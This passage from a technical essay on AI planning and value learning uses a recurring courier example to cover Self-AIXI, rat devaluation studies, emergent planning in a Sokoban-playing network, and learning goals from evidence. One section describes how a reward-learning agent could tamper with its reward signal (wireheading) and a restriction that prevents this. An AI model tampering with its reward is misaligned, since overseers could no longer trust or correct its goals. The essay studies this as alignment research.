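Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps two mixtures. One, $\xi$, covers the environments it might be in, as in AIXI. The other, $\zeta$ (zeta), covers the policies it might be following. After each of its own actions, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted that action. The value of an action $a$ after history $h$ is

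$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a),$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the weights of policies and environments, and $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the reward to expect in environment $\nu$ from taking $a$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. It therefore maximizes over its present action only, and relies on self-prediction for the rest.

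Suppose the courier knows the chance of snow but is unsure how he will react to it. He may be reckless and go on, or careful and turn back. The pass is worth 4 to a reckless courier and 7.6 to a careful one. If he gives the two possibilities equal weight, he values the pass at 5.8 and takes it. The first time he meets snow, he compares −20 for going on with −2 for turning back, and turns back. He now knows he is careful, so he values the pass at 7.6. AIXI would have found that value on the first day by working through the tree.

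Self-AIXI plans in the sense used so far, because it has a model of the environment, predicts the rewards that would follow each available action, and compares the totals. It evaluates imagined futures just as AIXI does. Catt and colleagues classify it as an agent without planning because they use "planning" and "search" interchangeably.

The main theorem is that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as it gains experience, in every environment in the class it considers. The proof assumes that the set of policies in Self-AIXI's self-model includes its own policy. Catt and colleagues leave the question of which interesting sets meet this requirement to future work.

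They also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its later decisions are not much worse after an action it avoids than after one it takes. Without this assumption, the courier can settle on the worse route. Suppose a night in the snow is worth −40 to him instead of −20, and he thinks he is reckless with probability 3/4. The pass is then worth nothing to a reckless courier and 7.6 to a careful one, so he values it at 1.9 and takes the valley road, which is worth 3. Because he never reaches the snow, he never discovers that he would turn back. Catt and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except in some exotic cases.

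A small experiment compared approximations of the two agents. The self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### Devalued food and wanted salt

Temporal-difference learning updates an action's stored value only after the agent takes the action and observes what follows. Psychologists have tested whether animals learn this way by changing the worth of an outcome while the animal cannot repeat the action.

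Adams and Dickinson did this with rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and delivered a second kind regardless of what the rats did. Then, with the lever out of reach, they used injections to make some rats sick after eating the first kind and others sick after eating the second. They then returned the lever but delivered no food. Rats pressed less if their aversion was to the pellets they used to earn than if it was to the free ones.

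Suppose each rat stored a value of 1 for pressing during training. The sickness did not follow a press, so the update rule leaves that value at 1 in both groups, and both should press equally until the absence of food lowers it. The difference between the groups suggests that the rats had learned which food the lever produced and that the food's current value to them affected their pressing. An association between the whole cage and bad food cannot easily explain why it mattered which kind of pellet had made them sick, because both kinds had arrived in the same cage. The lever itself may still have become unpleasant by association with the food, which would discourage pressing even if the rats did not consider the consequences.

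Longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less after devaluation if they had earned 100 pellets beforehand, but not if they had earned 500. An animal can apparently rely on the outcome's worth at first and on a stored value or habit later.

Rats may also need experience to learn what an outcome is worth to them. In 1992, Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were hungry. Although they had learned that the lever brought food, they pressed more only if they had previously eaten the pellets while hungry.

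Robinson and Berridge, in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), reported a case in which rats needed no such experience. Each time a metal lever came out of the wall, the rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, which Robinson and Berridge compared to the Dead Sea. The rats learned to shrink from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium and presented the lever again without any salt water. At the first encounter, the rats approached the lever and gnawed at it, though salt that strong had always tasted disgusting to them.

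The rats could hardly have learned the new value earlier in life. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency, because their diets contain plenty of salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that sodium-depleted rats also work harder at actions that used to bring salt, even if they have never been depleted before.

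A single stored value cannot account for this. If the lever had a value of −1 after training, it would still have that value at the test, because nothing had happened to correct it. Multiplying the stored value by the body's need doesn't help either, since −1 times any positive number is negative. The lever must have brought back something about salt in particular, which the rat could then value differently because its body had changed.

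Researchers disagree about what happens at that point. Berridge's theory of incentive salience builds on ideas from the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the theory's main step to Toates, who suggested that a learned cue interacts with the animal's internal state to produce motivation. On this account, the rat's desire arises when the rat meets the cue, and the rat need not foresee anything.

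A rival account keeps more of the standard learning theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes an ordinary reinforcement learner with an added drive function that tracks how far the body is from balance, so the same taste can be rewarding or not depending on need. Recordings from rats in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* are consistent with this. When rats with enough sodium tasted salt, their dopamine neurons' activity fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had previously seen for sugar.

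But those rats had salt in their mouths, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats received none during the test. A drive function could therefore explain why they approached the lever only if it applied to salt they merely expected. It would then be a small internal utility function that evaluates one taste, one step ahead. Alternatively, depleted rats may have an inborn tendency to approach anything associated with salt. Either explanation fits the results. Planning is unlikely, because the salt water had always come whatever the rats did, and gnawing the lever gained them nothing.

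### Plans inside a model-free agent

An agent trained only on actual rewards might develop an internal way to evaluate imagined futures because this helps it earn reward. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

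The program is DRC, a neural network whose memory has the same layout as the board. It runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its designers gave it no world model or search procedure, and it learned from 250 million moves. Even so, Bush and colleagues note that such agents do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

Bush and colleagues required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. To find plans, they trained linear classifiers to read the network's memory for a single square and predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A second set predicted the agent's own movements. Both sets were far more accurate than classifiers that saw only the board. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, giving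 it fifteen extra rounds of computation, the plans read from its memory predicted its later actions more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could move a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added patterns to its memory that stood for "never" along the short route and for the direction to take at the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, for changes to each of the network's three layers.

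| Change to the agent's memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned patterns | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that the agent has plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and consists of examples. In one, the agent starts to plan an obvious route for a box, drops that route because it is blocked, and plans a longer one. To drop a blocked route, an agent only has to detect that the route fails, not score how good different results would be. The main experiments used classifiers to look for future moves and pushes, not for a utility.

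Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to finding one by partly reverse-engineering a similar network. They identified 59 channels in its memory that mark its planned paths. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some of its connections extend a path by one square in the direction of a move, so they contain part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

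Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activity to a value function because it ranks the ways the agent might go. But it doesn't match the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, because the activity is no weaker for longer paths. The network usually prefers short paths only because they connect the box to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

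So training on actual outcomes can produce an agent that ranks imagined alternatives by something other than the score used to train it. The premises about planning require no more than that. The ranking is still far from a utility function on all histories, since the activity only ranks routes on a Sokoban board. The network also has an output trained to predict future reward, but this gives a value for the agent's current position, and neither study shows the agent applying it to positions it only imagines.

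In October 2026, Du and Chung used the Sokoban study to test AI research agents (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026). They gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban player and asked them whether it plans. Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. The agents were better at reading plans from the network than at manipulating them, and they did not discover that it searches from both ends. They had no web access, but the original paper had been public for over a year, so their underlying models may have been trained on it.

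### World models inside general agents

The Sokoban evidence covers only one game and one kind of network, the DRC, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that doesn't depend on how an agent works inside or how it was trained. It applies to agents that can pursue many different goals on request. A goal here is a sequence of conditions to meet in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest sequence. An agent is competent to depth $n$ if, for every goal up to that depth, it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

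From the choices of such an agent, an observer can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the pass is open with probability 0.8, and the agent reaches 80% of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 41 parts, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the courier can leave by the front door, and succeed if the pass is open on at most $k$ of his next ten trips over it, or leave by the back door, and succeed if it is open on more than $k$. The front door gives him a 0.32 probability of success for $k = 7$ and 0.62 for $k = 8$, so a courier who chooses well uses the back door for 7 and the front door for 8. An observer who sees him switch doors between 7 and 8 can infer that the pass is open about 80% of the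 time, even if the courier has never said so.

The original theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly among immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though for agents that act at random the theorem needs a failure rate $\delta$ below one half.

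An agent with a single goal needs to know much less about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward function contains $n \log m$ bits of information about the environment, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full world model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

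Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a utility function. The observer has to know the agent's goals to work out the model.

Letcher and colleagues derive a world model from stored values in a similar way. Suppose we know that the courier values the pass at 4, earns 10 when it is open and loses 20 when snow closes it. If $p$ is the probability that the pass is open, then $10p - 20(1-p) = 4$, so $p = 0.8$. His stored value implies this probability even though he has never estimated it.

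With many possible next states, one value isn't enough to identify the world model, because different worlds can produce the same value. In a maze, for example, the value of a place may reflect only its distance from the goal. Letcher and colleagues proved that values for enough different goals determine a single world model. In a simulated building with four rooms, they recovered the layout almost perfectly from an agent trained on one goal. When moves were uncertain, they needed more goals: 4 with wind and 20 with random teleporting.

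Letcher and colleagues also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a simulated arm to four positions. They trained new policies entirely inside that model, and these policies could bring the arm to a required speed almost as well as possible. The original agent's values had therefore contained enough information to plan for the new goal, but Letcher and colleagues had to write the reward function because the agent had never been trained on a goal involving speed.

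## Planning for a goal known only through evidence

Letcher and colleagues knew what they wanted the simulated arm to do, so they could write a reward function for it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats this as the normal arrangement. The utility function is external to both the agent and its environment, and it defines the problem the designer has to solve. The agent may contain an explicit copy of the function, but it doesn't have to. For many goals, however, no designer can write the function down, and the agent has to work out from evidence what to pursue.

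Suppose the courier's employer keeps two tables of payments. The first has the familiar 10 for an early arrival, −20 for a night in the snow and 3 for a late arrival. The second is for customers who are out until the evening. If he reaches such a customer early, he has to leave the parcel in the rain, and his employer deducts 5. She pays nothing if he arrives the next day after a night in the snow, and 8 if he arrives late, when the customer is at home. The courier has seen both tables but doesn't know which applies today. From what he has heard about the customer, he gives the first table a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3.

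### Dewey's rule

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed a rule for agents in this position. The agent has a set of candidate utility functions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and, for any history, a probability that each candidate is the true one. It values an action $x$ at

$$EU(x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x) \sum_i P(u_i \mid h)\, u_i(h)$$

and takes the action with the highest value. The outer sum is the usual average over histories. The inner sum scores a history by every candidate and weights each score by that candidate's probability.

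These probabilities depend on the imagined history, so they reflect evidence the agent does not have yet. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent judges each future by the distribution over utility functions that would apply if that future happened. In the essay's example, a drone is bringing you a sandwich and can fly to your workplace or your home. Suppose it can also phone you on the way. When it imagines a future in which you say you are at home, it should score a delivery there by what it would then know, even if your workplace seems more likely now.

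AIXI also learns from its rewards, but it counts the rewards in an imagined history as that history's utility. Under Dewey's rule, a reward or an answer on the telephone can be only evidence about a history's utility.

### A single estimated utility

The inner sum depends only on $h$, so it is itself a function on histories:

$$\bar u(h) = \sum_i P(u_i \mid h)\, u_i(h), \qquad EU(x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, \bar u(h).$$

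The second formula is the one the driver used, with $\bar u$ in place of $u$. An agent that is unsure of its goal can therefore plan exactly as if it knew the goal, by using its estimated utility. For the courier,

$$\bar u(h_1) = 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-5) = 5.5,$$
$$\bar u(h_2) = 0.7 \times (-20) + 0.3 \times 0 = -14,$$
$$\bar u(h_3) = 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 8 = 4.5.$$

The pass is worth 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × (−14) = 1.6 and the valley road 4.5, so he takes the valley road.

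He chooses the valley even though the first table is more likely and favors the pass. In the first table, the pass is worth 4 and the valley 3, so choosing the valley would leave him worse off by 1. In the second, the pass is worth −4 and the valley 8, so choosing the pass would leave him worse off by 12. He should choose the pass only if he is more than 12/13 (about 92%) sure of the first table.

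A planner that is uncertain about its goal therefore has an estimated internal utility function instead of a known one, and it still needs to evaluate the histories it imagines. The true utility is external to the courier and his estimate of it is internal, as when he guessed the payments.

An agent could not compute the inner sum term by term if there were millions of candidates. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses a similar sum and points out that the agent need not define or store each candidate, as long as it can calculate or estimate the total. A learned reward model might do this, since its network need not contain a list of possible goals. The sum also assumes that every candidate assigns a number to every history. This is in doubt, for instance, in the case Wyeth and Hutter study, where some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history.

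### What it is worth to ask

Before he leaves, the courier could telephone his employer and ask which table applies. The table below shows how his estimated utility for each journey and the resulting value of each road depend on what he has heard.

| What he has heard | $h_1$ (early) | $h_2$ (snow) | $h_3$ (late) | Pass | Valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | −14 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
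| "The first table" | 10 | −20 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| "The second table" | −5 | 0 | 8 | −4 | 8 |

If she names the first table, he will take the pass and expect 4. If she names the second, he will take the valley road and get 8. Before he calls, he therefore expects

$$0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 8 = 5.2.$$

Without the call he expects 4.5, so he should be willing to pay up to 0.7 for it.

The same journey appears in the table with three different estimated utilities, because making it after a telephone call is a different history from making it without one. If the courier had only the first row, he could still choose the right road today. But he could not calculate the value of the call, which depends on how it would change his estimates.

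Evidence that can't change the courier's choice is worth nothing to him. Suppose a neighbor of the customer offers a guess that is right 80% of the time. If the neighbor names the first table, the courier's probability for it rises from 0.7 to about 0.90, which is still below 12/13, so he takes the valley road whatever the neighbor says. If the guess is right 90% of the time, the same answer raises the probability to about 0.95, and he takes the pass. Before hearing this more reliable guess, he expects 4.77, which is 0.27 more than he would expect without it, so the guess is worth 0.27.

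An agent that judges its later choices by its present probabilities will see no value in asking. The courier would take the pass after one answer (probability 0.7) and the valley road after the other (probability 0.3), but he would value these choices at 1.6 and 4.5, as he does now. The average is 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 2.47, less than the 4.5 he expects without calling, so he would refuse to call even if the call were free.

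Armstrong shows that a small, common change to the formula produces this mistake. In his example, taken from a comedy sketch, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. If it doesn't ask which is right, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5. Asking is worth only 1 when judged by the agent's present probabilities, so it doesn't ask. Under Dewey's rule, asking is worth 2, the average of one cake worth 1 and three deaths worth 3, so the agent should ask.

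If the agent applies the rule correctly and cannot influence what it will learn, an answer it gets without giving anything up never lowers the expected value of its choice. An agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, examines this problem.

### Learning from what people do

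Dewey's rule requires a probability for each candidate given each history, so the designers have to decide what counts as evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a person's behavior as evidence. In its model, a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates that distribution as it watches the human act.

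The robot's aim is always to get a high reward for her, and it does not adopt her desires as its own. If it sees her making coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

In one example, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes a larger batch. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and at first the robot considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. When she makes two staples, the robot infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Of its three options, it then chooses to make 90 staples (worth 75 by this estimate) over 90 paperclips (worth 15) or 50 of each (worth 50).

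Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot has nothing more to learn, its best policy is to maximize the mean of the reward functions it considers possible, which is again the estimated utility. In the office example, the robot can use the mean of $\theta$ because the reward is linear in $\theta$. In general, the agent has to average the rewards, not the parameters. For example, if a customer lives at either number 2 or number 10, a courier who averages the house numbers will deliver the parcel to number 6, which is the wrong house in either case.

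The human can also choose actions that give the robot better evidence. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each and the robot knows that she is teaching it, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

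Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen reward settings. The robot had less regret after a demonstration designed to teach than after one by an expert who only collected reward. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. The demonstrator who was teaching visited both good areas.

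Solving such games exactly takes a lot of computation, because the method has to consider every way the human's action could depend on $\theta$. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid this that reduces the computation exponentially and no longer requires the human to be rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human's strategy still includes teaching.

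Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that it is best to build machines that converge to the right purpose, rather than to put a specific purpose into them. Their robot can start without knowing which supplies the human prefers, but it still has to assign a numerical value to each batch it might make.

### Learning from rewards

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), the evidence is a reward. A principal, such as a chess judge, observes the state of the world and sends the agent a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent has a prior probability $C(u)$ for each candidate utility function $u$. When it receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate that assigns $s$ a utility other than $r$.

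The example has two possible results, a neutral one and a lost game. Both candidates assign 0 to the neutral result. The first, which has probability 2/3, assigns −1 to a loss, and the second assigns 1. If the agent loses and receives −1, it knows the first candidate is correct. Before the game, it values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral result.

Treating rewards as evidence is not enough to make such an agent differ from one that pursues reward. Any candidate that survives a reward of $r$ in state $s$ assigns $s$ a utility of $r$, so the estimated utility always equals the reward the agent sees. Without a further restriction, the agent therefore chooses as a reward-seeking agent would, even where that means tampering with the reward. Everitt and Hutter restrict it to actions after which the rewards it predicts have the same probabilities as the ones its candidates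 would lead it to expect. They prove that the value of a permitted action is then

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$. The reward no longer appears in the formula, and the agent maximizes its estimated utility under the prior.

The reward drops out because, although some rewards would make a candidate more likely and others less likely, the agent expects the probabilities to stay the same on average. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so the agent has no later decision in which to use what it learns. The courier's telephone call was useful only because he chose his road afterwards. Everitt and Hutter note that with several steps, an agent that kept using the same prior would never learn.

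The designers can derive the prior from the agent's own predictions of reward instead of writing it by hand. Everitt and Hutter did this in a toy model with ten candidate functions, using just two states in which they knew that nothing had interfered with the signal. They leave open how well this works for infinite sets of candidates, or when no prior over the candidates quite matches the agent's predictions. They also point out that the evidence could be something other than a reward, such as an action the principal takes or recommends to the agent.

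### Learning from experiments

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent gets its evidence from its own experiments. A function on the history of observations is no longer enough to describe the agent's goal, so the essay replaces it with an "instrumental reward function", which it defines in two equivalent ways. It also proves a bound on the agent's regret.

The robot that does not know whether gold or silver is heavier can weigh a ball before it starts sorting. Suppose weighing takes as long as sorting ten balls, and the robot has time to sort $n$. If it guesses, it has an even chance of being right, so it expects to earn $n/2$. If it weighs a ball first, it earns $n - 10$. Weighing is worthwhile if the robot has time to sort more than twenty balls. The calculation has the same form as the courier's decision about the telephone, but the robot gets its answer from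 scales, so it needs no theory of how people behave.

### A goal defined by a computation nobody can run

Suppose the employer tells the courier that the right payments are the ones she would settle on if she could think about them for a thousand years. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world in a similar way, as how good its author would judge that world to be after an idealized process of reflection. He does this because his preferences probably have no simple description, and if they have one he doesn't know it. This approach is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Pablo's online encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

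Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a formal version in which the goal is the output of a program that would have to run for an extremely long time. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

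Such a definition determines an exact utility, but the agent cannot calculate it. In practice, the function is therefore external to the agent, like the function that depended on the factors of a thousand-digit number. The agent needs an estimate to plan, and it can usually form one. The courier knows his employer has always hated accidents, so he can infer that she would probably still deduct a lot for a night in the snow even if she thought about it for a thousand years. He is less sure that she would still care whether a parcel arrives at noon or at six.

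An estimate of this kind doesn't fit neatly into Dewey's rule. A program's output is a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1. An agent that cannot run the program needs a way to assign intermediate probabilities, as people do when they give a 50% chance that some remote digit of π is even. The agent can also improve its estimate by thinking longer, without any new percept, so two agents with the same history may disagree about a utility because one has done more calculation. In Dewey's rule, however, the probabilities $P(u_i \mid h)$ depend only on the history.

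It is also unclear whether a real agent could reason about so abstract a definition well enough for its estimate to be useful.

### What the evidence leaves open

All of these agents use evidence from their actual histories to score imagined ones, but that evidence alone cannot determine the scores. Whatever number we pick for a history the agent has not lived through, some utility function assigns it that number and agrees with every score so far. Suppose the courier has driven through the valley 300 times for the same customer and been paid 3 every time. He can rule out the second table. But if he had never seen the tables, he could not tell from these payments whether he would lose 20 or 2,000 for a night in the snow. With 10 for an early arrival, the pass is worth 4 in the first case and −392 in the second.

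Watching an expert can also leave the expert's utility function undetermined. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) constructs two utility functions on total reward that both fit an expert's behavior in one problem, and compares them in a second problem with different rewards. In the second problem, one policy ends with a total of 0.5 or 1.5, each with probability one half. The other ends with 1 nine times out of ten and with 0 otherwise. Both utility functions give the first policy an expected utility of 0.80, but one gives the second policy 0.81 and the other gives it 0.72. An agent that had learned from the expert's behavior in the first problem could not tell which policy the expert would prefer in the second.

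Watching the expert in more situations can narrow this kind of gap. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a problem that remains even if the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. People make mistakes, so their behavior depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. The paper represents a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy $p(R)$.

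For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy. If the driver takes the pass every morning, she may want to arrive early and be choosing well, she may want nothing in particular and take the pass out of habit, or she may hate arriving early and be extremely bad at getting what she wants. An agent that cannot rule out any reward function has no safe policy, because whatever it does, its regret under some reward function would be at least half the largest possible.

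Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Describing a person as a creature of habit takes little more than a list of what she does. A realistic description is probably longer, because it also has to include her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. They offer this difference in length as a conjecture, and the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions.

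Their argument about opposite goals needs much weaker assumptions. In any description of a person, one can reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that she wants the opposite and does the opposite of what would get it. The new description gives the same behavior and is only slightly longer. If an agent that follows Dewey's rule considers the reward functions $R$ and $-R$ equally probable, the two cancel, its estimated utility is 0 for every history, and it has no reason to choose one action over another.

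Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about wants and mistakes that they did not learn from observation, and they hope that a machine could infer the rest from a few such assumptions and enough data. The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the driver who always does the opposite of what she wants. This assumption works badly when mistakes are systematic. If the driver always underestimates the chance of snow, an observer who assumes her mistakes are random will conclude that she doesn't much mind sleeping in the car.

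The courier can also ask about journeys he has not made. If his employer tells him that she would deduct 20 for a night in the snow, her actual answer is evidence about an imagined night. He has to assume that she answers truthfully and knows what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions.

Predictions have the same problem. Past weather proves nothing about tomorrow's without an assumption that links the two, and nobody concludes that agents can do without world models. But the courier will find out tomorrow whether his forecast was right, and he can then correct his model. If he never sees a score, or if the evidence fits a goal and its opposite equally well, waiting will not correct his estimate of the goal, and he may go on planning for the wrong one.

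### A common scale

The scale of a single utility function does not affect an agent's choice, but scale can affect the choice when the agent averages several functions.

Suppose the courier has never seen the second table and has inferred it by watching a colleague who knows it. The colleague's choices would be the same if every payment in the table were a tenth as large, so they fit the numbers −0.5, 0 and 0.8 as well as −5, 0 and 8. With the smaller numbers,

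$$EU(a) = 0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times (-0.4) = 2.68, \qquad EU(b) = 0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 2.34,$$

and he takes the pass instead of the valley road. The two versions of the second table express the same preferences, and his beliefs about the roads and the customer have not changed. The zero point is less troublesome. Adding 100 to every entry in the second table adds 30 to the value of both roads, which makes no difference as long as his choice of road does not affect which table is more probable.

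*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about values such as those a society might hold. It defines an agent's value system as a ranking, which many different functions can represent. It assumes that all agents understand each value in the same way, to make their value systems easier to compare.

Sometimes the evidence sets the scale. The courier's real tables are both in money, so a payment of 8 means the same in each. In Everitt and Hutter's model, every candidate has to predict the actual rewards, so dividing all of a candidate's numbers by ten would make its predictions wrong. In the office supplies example, the designers set the scale instead, by making the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1. That makes a paperclip worth as much to someone who wants only paperclips as a staple is to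 someone who wants only staples, an assumption that nothing the human does could confirm or refute.

Where the evidence doesn't set a scale, one could rescale every candidate to the same range. Hibbard, for example, uses utility functions with values from 0 to 1. If the courier rescales both tables so that the worst journey scores 0 and the best 1, the pass is worth about 0.58 and the valley road 0.84. But the result depends on journeys he will never make. Suppose both tables also have an entry for losing the van in a lake, which neither road passes. The first table deducts 20 for this, the same as for a night in the snow, and the second deducts 1,000. After rescaling, the three ordinary journeys all score between 0.98 and 1 by the second table, so that table hardly affects his choice, and he takes the pass instead.

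He could also ignore the scales and follow whichever table is more probable, and he would take the pass here too. But he would still take it if the second table deducted a million for an early arrival, so this rule ignores the stakes even when he knows them.

A better solution exists if somebody has preferences that cover both cases. The courier can ask his employer how sure he should be that the first table is right before he takes the pass. If she says 12/13, the numbers −5, 0 and 8 are on the same scale as those in the first table. If she says 60%, he should multiply those numbers by 0.125. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method again, applied to a gamble over which table is right. It works because the employer cares about both kinds of customer and can weigh one against the other. If the candidates were the wishes of two people, or two rival moral theories, there might be nobody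 whose answer could settle the matter, and then the agent's designer would have to choose the scale.

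## Histories the agent cannot evaluate

Every payment table so far has had an entry for every journey. Suppose the driver's own table has a gap. She still values an early arrival at 10 and a late one at 3, but she has never spent a night in a freezing car and can't say how bad it would be. Mathematicians call a function with such gaps a partial function.

If $u$ is the missing utility, the pass is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2$u$ = 8 + 0.2$u$. As in her first calculation, that beats the valley road's 3 whenever $u$ is above −25, so she doesn't need to know $u$ exactly. If she knows only that $u$ lies between −50 and −10, the pass is worth between −2 and 6, and she can't tell which route is better.

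Two plans may also both risk a history the agent cannot evaluate. Suppose rocks block the valley road on 5% of days, and she would then spend the same kind of night in the car. The valley road is now worth 2.85 + 0.05$u$, and the pass is better if $u$ is above about −34. If rocks blocked the road on 20% of days, 0.2$u$ would appear in the values of both routes and cancel, so the pass would be better by 5.6 however bad the night was.

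### Filling a gap

When a bound on the missing utility isn't enough to choose between plans, the agent needs a rule for plans that might lead to a history it can't score. It could exclude such plans, assume the worst, or use its prior expectation of the missing utility, averaged over candidate utility functions as in value learning.

The three rules can lead to three different choices. Suppose there is also a forest road. On 99% of days it gets the driver there in the afternoon, which is worth 4, and on the other 1% she spends the night in the car. She is sure that no journey could be worth less than −50, and from her friends' stories she expects the night to be worth about −20.

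| Rule | Pass | Forest | Valley | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the plan | excluded | excluded | 3 | Valley |
| Assume the worst (−50) | −2 | 3.46 | 3 | Forest |
| Use the prior expectation (−20) | 4 | 3.76 | 3 | Pass |

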